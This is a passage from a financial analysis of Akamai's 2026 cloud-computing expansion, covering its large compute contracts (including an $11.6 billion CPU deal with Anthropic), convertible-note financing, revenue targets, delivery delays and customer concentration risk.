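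| August | Over $600 million | 4 years | Over $150 million | Unnamed US robotics developer | GPUs | Part of an investment of up to $500 million |
| 24 September | $11.6 billion | 7 years | $1.66 billion | Anthropic | Mainly ordinary processors | About $5.5 billion |

The February contract makes up less than 2% of this total. Akamai also has many smaller customers. In August, Akamai put its multi-year CIS commitments for the year at more than $2.8 billion, about $200 million more than the combined value of the three large contracts it had announced by then.

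Akamai has revealed very little about what the May customer will run. On the May call, McGowan described the contract as a fixed amount of capacity for seven years, with no charge based on usage, so the revenue will be as steady as subscription revenue once all the equipment is running. He expected Akamai to receive everything it needed for the contract within twelve months.

The robotics contract used up GPUs that Akamai had decided in February to buy without a customer for them. On the August call, McGowan said that GPU capacity was "completely sold out" and that earlier orders covered much of what the robotics developer needed (Akamai). The gamble seems to have worked, and Akamai then repeated it on a larger scale, planning to spend up to $500 million on more GPUs, some for customers who had not yet signed. It expected to pay only about $60 million of that in 2026.

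### The September contract with Anthropic

Anthropic's $11.6 billion contract is mainly for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every computer. Large AI models usually run on GPUs, but much of the software around them runs on CPUs. For example, an AI agent can test a program or search files on an ordinary server. Anthropic probably needs the capacity for tasks like these. Akamai is therefore selling Anthropic a different product from the February cluster, and the contract's success would be weak evidence that Akamai is good at running GPU clusters.

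Anthropic also has an option to order about $9 billion more, which would bring the total to $20.6 billion. According to Lincoln, McGowan said Akamai's revenue forecast for 2028 assumes no orders under the option.

Akamai also gave Anthropic a warrant for up to about 5% of its shares. Akamai had 144 million shares at the end of June, so the full warrant would cover around 7 million. For every $10 the share price is above the price set in the warrant, Anthropic would gain about $72 million. Akamai's other shareholders would bear this cost because they would own a smaller part of the company. US accounting rules generally treat a warrant given to a customer as a discount, so the warrant also reduces the revenue Akamai can report.

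Akamai's share price still rose more than 20% on the deal, according to the headline of *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal* (Riley, 2026). In February it had fallen after Akamai announced far smaller investments. One likely reason for the difference is that almost all of the new spending was for a customer that had already signed.

Akamai is still fairly new to contracts of this size. Two companies that specialize in GPU clouds signed much larger ones in September 2025, CoreWeave with Meta for up to $14.2 billion and Nebius with Microsoft for $17.4 billion. Akamai's February contract is worth about 1% of either.

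### How good are the large contracts for Akamai?

Akamai's rule of thumb was that $1 of capex brings in about $1 of revenue a year. The two seven-year contracts bring in less than a third of that:

| Contract | Revenue per year for $1 of capex | Revenue over the whole contract for $1 of capex |
|---|---|---|
| February (estimate at $2.00 per GPU-hour) | $0.70 | $2.80 |
| May | $0.32 | $2.20 |
| September | $0.30 | $2.10 |

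The February row uses the estimate from the previous section and leaves out the customer's spending on other services. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, its figures would fall to $0.53 a year and $2.10 over the contract, about the same as the September total.

The longer contracts make up for some of the difference. Akamai expects this year's contracts to bring in about $2.2 billion a year once they are all running at full capacity, by the end of 2028. Lincoln reports that Akamai forecasts an adjusted EBITDA margin of about 75% on them at that point. EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes and depreciation, so it leaves out the cost of the hardware. If this margin also applies to the September contract on its own, the hardware pays for itself in

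$5.5 billion ÷ ($1.66 billion × 75%) ≈ 4.4 years.

That is more than twice the estimate of 2.0 years for the February contract, but Anthropic has committed to seven years.

Akamai expects an after-tax return of about 13% a year on the deals, which is consistent with its other figures. At a 75% margin, the September contract produces $1.24 billion a year, or about $1.15 billion after tax at Akamai's usual 19% rate. Seven years of that income on a $5.5 billion outlay gives a return of roughly 12% a year. McGowan said that other large deals under negotiation often have much higher returns because they are smaller or shorter. Anthropic therefore seems to have received a good price for its large order.

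The expected operating margin, which includes hardware costs, is about 30%. On the August call, McGowan had said that operating margins on large contracts typically range from the low 20s to the low 30s. Akamai had signed the $200 million contract by then, but he declined to discuss any contract individually.

### Where does the money come from?

On 7 May, McGowan told analysts that Akamai had so far paid for its expansion with its own funds. It had $1.7 billion in cash and securities and could borrow another $1 billion from its banks. Later that month, it sold $3.5 billion of convertible notes, half due in 2030 and half in 2032, and received $3.45 billion after the costs of the sale.

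A convertible note is a bond that its holder can exchange for shares at a set price. Akamai's older notes due in 2033 have a conversion price of $93.01, so a $1,000 note can be exchanged for 10.75 shares. Those shares would be worth about $1,446 at $134.54 each, the average price Akamai paid when it bought back stock in the second quarter. If the share price had stayed below $93.01, the holder could have waited and received the $1,000 in 2033.

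Because investors may gain so much from the shares, they accept a low interest rate. The notes Akamai sold in May pay no interest. An ordinary loan of $3.5 billion at 5% would cost $175 million a year in interest.

In return for this cheap money, Akamai may have to issue new shares, which would dilute its existing shareholders. To limit the dilution, it spent $894 million on options that offset the new shares. It also sold warrants for $657 million. These are separate from Anthropic's warrants, and they weaken the options' protection if the share price rises far enough. After the warrant sale, the options cost Akamai a net $237 million, leaving about $3.2 billion from the May financing to spend.

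Notes outstanding rose from $4.1 billion to almost $7.6 billion in one quarter, but at the end of June most of the new money was still in the bank:

| | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes | $4.11 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Cash and securities | $1.73 billion | $4.62 billion |
| Notes minus cash and securities | $2.37 billion | $2.95 billion |

The last row rose by only about $570 million, and Akamai spent $410 million on its own shares during the quarter. In August, it paused these purchases to save money for the cloud business. It earned $32 million in interest in the second quarter and paid $9 million.

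The June balance sheet lists $1.7 billion of the notes as debt that could come due within a year. These are probably the notes due in 2033, because the amount matches. Holders can often convert such notes early when the share price is well above the conversion price. Akamai has other notes that mature in 2027.

Akamai will spend the cash quickly. Its capex was $464 million in the third quarter, and it expects to spend $2.4 billion to $2.6 billion in the fourth, including about $1.7 billion to buy memory and other components for Anthropic in advance. For the full year, capex will be about 80% of revenue, compared with the 23% to 26% Akamai forecast in February.

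If Akamai's operations keep producing about $320 million in cash per quarter and it pays for all the equipment promptly, it will have roughly $2 billion left at the end of the year, with around $3.8 billion still to spend on the September contract. According to Lincoln, Akamai plans to fund its expansion through 2028 and repay the 2027 notes mainly from existing cash and future cash flow, possibly with some additional financing. That looks tight, and more borrowing seems likely unless customers pay a lot in advance.

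### Cloud revenue so far

Akamai's CIS revenue has grown every quarter, but more slowly compared with the year before:

| Quarter | CIS revenue | Change from a year earlier | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $94 million | +45% | +16% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $95 million | +40% | +1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $99 million | +39% | +5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $109 million | +34% | +10% |

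Growth from a year earlier is slowing, partly because CIS revenue rose quickly in the second half of 2025, so each new quarter is compared with a higher figure. But growth from one quarter to the next has picked up since the beginning of 2026. Very little of the revenue so far comes from this year's large contracts, which were not due to start until the fourth quarter.

Akamai also received some GPUs a few weeks late, after the end of June. On the August call, McGowan said the delay would mean a few weeks less revenue from contracts due to start in the third quarter, so he did not expect CIS growth to accelerate until the fourth quarter.

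### What does the fourth quarter have to bring?

In May, Akamai reported 40% growth in CIS revenue for the first quarter, and on the call that day McGowan raised the target for the full year from 45–50% to at least 50%. CIS brought in $314 million in 2025, so the new target requires about $471 million in 2026. The first three quarters add up to $303 million. The fourth quarter therefore has to bring in

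$471 million − $303 million = $168 million.

That would be 54% more than in the third quarter and 79% more than a year earlier. The official target excludes currency effects, but these have changed CIS growth by no more than about one percentage point in any quarter this year.

On the August call, Akamai kept the target. Morgan Stanley's Sanjit Singh asked why McGowan was confident of such a "hockey stick", a nearly flat line that turns sharply upward. McGowan replied that Akamai didn't need to sign anything more, only to take delivery of the equipment, install it and start charging for it.

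Even on the original schedule, the February and May contracts could not have closed the gap alone. The May contract was supposed to bring in $20 million to $25 million in the fourth quarter, and the February contract $12.5 million at most. Adding those amounts to the third quarter's revenue gives up to $147 million. The remaining $21 million had to come from other customers, including those who had reserved the GPUs that arrived late.

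On the November call, McGowan said that further delays, caused by problems with suppliers and with other companies' data centers, would move about $30 million of revenue from the fourth quarter into 2027. If Akamai had been exactly on course for 50% growth for the year, this would reduce it to about 40%.

Lincoln's account of that call does not mention the 50% target, but Akamai's own forecast leaves almost no room for it. The company expects total revenue of $1.145 billion to $1.170 billion in the fourth quarter. What remains for CIS depends on security and delivery:

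| Assumption about security and delivery | CIS revenue in the fourth quarter | CIS growth for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue 4% higher than a year earlier, as in the third quarter | $104 million to $129 million | 30% to 38% |
| Combined revenue the same as in the third quarter | $132 million to $157 million | 39% to 47% |

If Akamai's total revenue matches its forecast, CIS can reach $168 million only if the other businesses bring in $11 million to $36 million less than in the third quarter. That is unlikely, since security is growing and delivery brought in more at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2026. Akamai could beat its total forecast, but it will probably miss even the 45% at the bottom of its February range, which would require $152 million from CIS.

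Missing the target would be embarrassing because Akamai raised it in May and confirmed it in August. The miss would matter less financially, because McGowan said the delays do not reduce the contracts' total value.

### Has Akamai delivered the $200 million cluster?

Akamai has probably delivered at least part of the $200 million contract. On the May call, McGowan said Akamai was about to receive the GPUs it had discussed three months earlier. Some shipments, which made up a large part of the year's investment, then slipped from June into July. Second-quarter capex was $347 million instead of the expected $433 million or more, and McGowan attributed most of the difference to late GPUs. He did not say whether any of the late GPUs were for this customer.

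In August, he still expected the big contracts to start producing revenue in the fourth quarter. He also said that large deals usually take Akamai six to nine months from signing to first revenue. Nine months from the February announcement would be mid-November.

The latest update came on the 5 November call, when, according to Lincoln, Leighton said that two of Akamai's first three large CIS deals were generating revenue and that the third would follow later in the quarter. Lincoln does not identify the deals. If Leighton meant the February, May and August contracts, the one not yet generating revenue is most likely the robotics contract, since McGowan had not expected significant revenue from it until 2027. The February contract would then be one of the two already generating revenue.

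But he may have been counting the $100 million contract from 2025, which began to bring in revenue a year ago. In that case, either the February or the May contract had not yet brought in any revenue.

The $30 million delay, which affects two deals, is another reason for caution. The robotics contract was expected to bring in hardly any revenue in 2026, so it can't account for much of the delay. The February and May contracts together were expected to bring in only $32.5 million to $37.5 million in the fourth quarter. If they are the two delayed deals, most of that revenue has moved into 2027, and the $200 million customer may be paying for only a small part of its cluster so far.

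McGowan said the problems had been solved and that Akamai would not have to pay penalties. At full capacity, the contract would provide about 4% of the $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in CIS revenue that Akamai forecasts for 2027.

### Dependence on Anthropic

If Bloomberg is right about the May contract, Anthropic accounts for about 93% of the money that cloud customers have committed to Akamai this year. Anthropic's two contracts together average $1.9 billion a year. Akamai expects total revenue of more than $7 billion in 2028, so Anthropic could provide around a quarter of Akamai's revenue by the end of that year.

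Akamai's main answer is that its large contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the capacity it reserved even if it doesn't use it. McGowan also said Akamai considers a customer's credit quality before signing. Take-or-pay terms protect Akamai well if a customer changes its plans, but much less if the customer runs out of money. Anthropic would have to keep paying for seven years in an industry that changes very quickly.

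McGowan was speaking about large contracts in general, including deals Akamai had already signed, so the February contract is probably also take-or-pay. In that case, the customer would still owe money if it stopped using the cluster after two years, which would partly answer the open question about the contract's exit terms.

The CPUs also offer some protection, because many kinds of businesses use ordinary servers. Akamai could probably find other customers for them more easily than for thousands of specialized AI chips. But renting out $5.5 billion worth of servers quickly would be hard, and Akamai might have to accept much lower prices.

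### How long will the hardware last?

In its forecasts for the seven-year contracts, Akamai seems to assume that the equipment will last the full term. The gap between the 75% EBITDA margin and the 30% operating margin, 45% of revenue, is presumably mostly depreciation. For the September contract, that gap would be about $750 million a year. At that rate, Akamai would take a little over seven years to write off $5.5 billion.

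If Akamai had to replace the servers after five years instead of seven, depreciation would rise to $1.1 billion a year, or 66% of the contract's revenue, and the operating margin would fall from about 30% to 9%. CPUs usually stay useful longer than AI chips, but seven years is still a long time for a server that runs day and night.

Falling rental prices matter less during the contracts, because customers have already committed to the full amount. They matter more for the February cluster after its four-year contract ends, and for the extra GPUs Akamai is buying for future customers. McGowan said many customers reserve capacity months in advance, so Akamai doesn't have to order too far ahead. He also said most of the growth comes from customers with long commitments, which reduces the risk of idle GPUs.

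### Debt and the wider AI boom

Akamai's debt looks manageable for now. The company still had an investment-grade credit rating in August, and the new notes pay no interest. The main danger is that the share price could be low when the notes mature. Holders would then want cash instead of shares, and Akamai would have to find up to $1.75 billion in 2030 and again in 2032. If the cloud business had failed by then, the share price would probably be low and new loans expensive.

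By the end of 2030, the September contract will have brought in only part of its revenue, but the hardware should have earned back most of its cost if Akamai's margin figures are right. McGowan also stressed that the large deals produce a lot of cash once the initial spending is over. The hardest period is therefore likely to be 2027 and 2028, when Akamai has to pay for most of the equipment while revenue is still growing.

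Akamai's $3.5 billion of borrowing is far smaller than that of the largest cloud companies. In late November, Reuters reported that they were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. If lenders became nervous about AI in general, Akamai could find it harder to borrow even if its own customers were paying on time.

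The Bank also described AI financing as increasingly "circular". Anthropic's warrant is a mild example, because it lets Akamai's most important customer profit when its own orders help raise Akamai's share price.

### More delays?

Late deliveries are the risk that has already occurred. In August, McGowan said Akamai was "on track with everything", but three months later he announced the $30 million delay. Leighton compared the remaining work to a "punch list", the small jobs left at the end of a building project, and said the 2027 forecast allows for further delays.

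For the September contract, Akamai has secured all the data center space and power and about 70% of the hardware, memory and other components. If the rest becomes more expensive, the price Anthropic pays can rise. This should protect Akamai's margins, but it won't make missing parts arrive sooner.

Because data center costs arrive before revenue, McGowan expects the operating margin to reach its low in the first half of 2027, about one percentage point below its current 25%. Lease accounting could lower it by another one to two points over the year. Akamai forecasts earnings of $6.47 to $6.68 per share for 2026, down from $7.12 in 2025, even though revenue is rising.

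The 2027 forecast also depends heavily on the second half of the year. McGowan expects only 25% to 30% of CIS revenue to arrive in the first half, an average of $138 million to $195 million per quarter. The average would have to rise to between $385 million and $488 million per quarter in the second half. A delay of a few months during that period could easily cost Akamai several times the $30 million it has just postponed.
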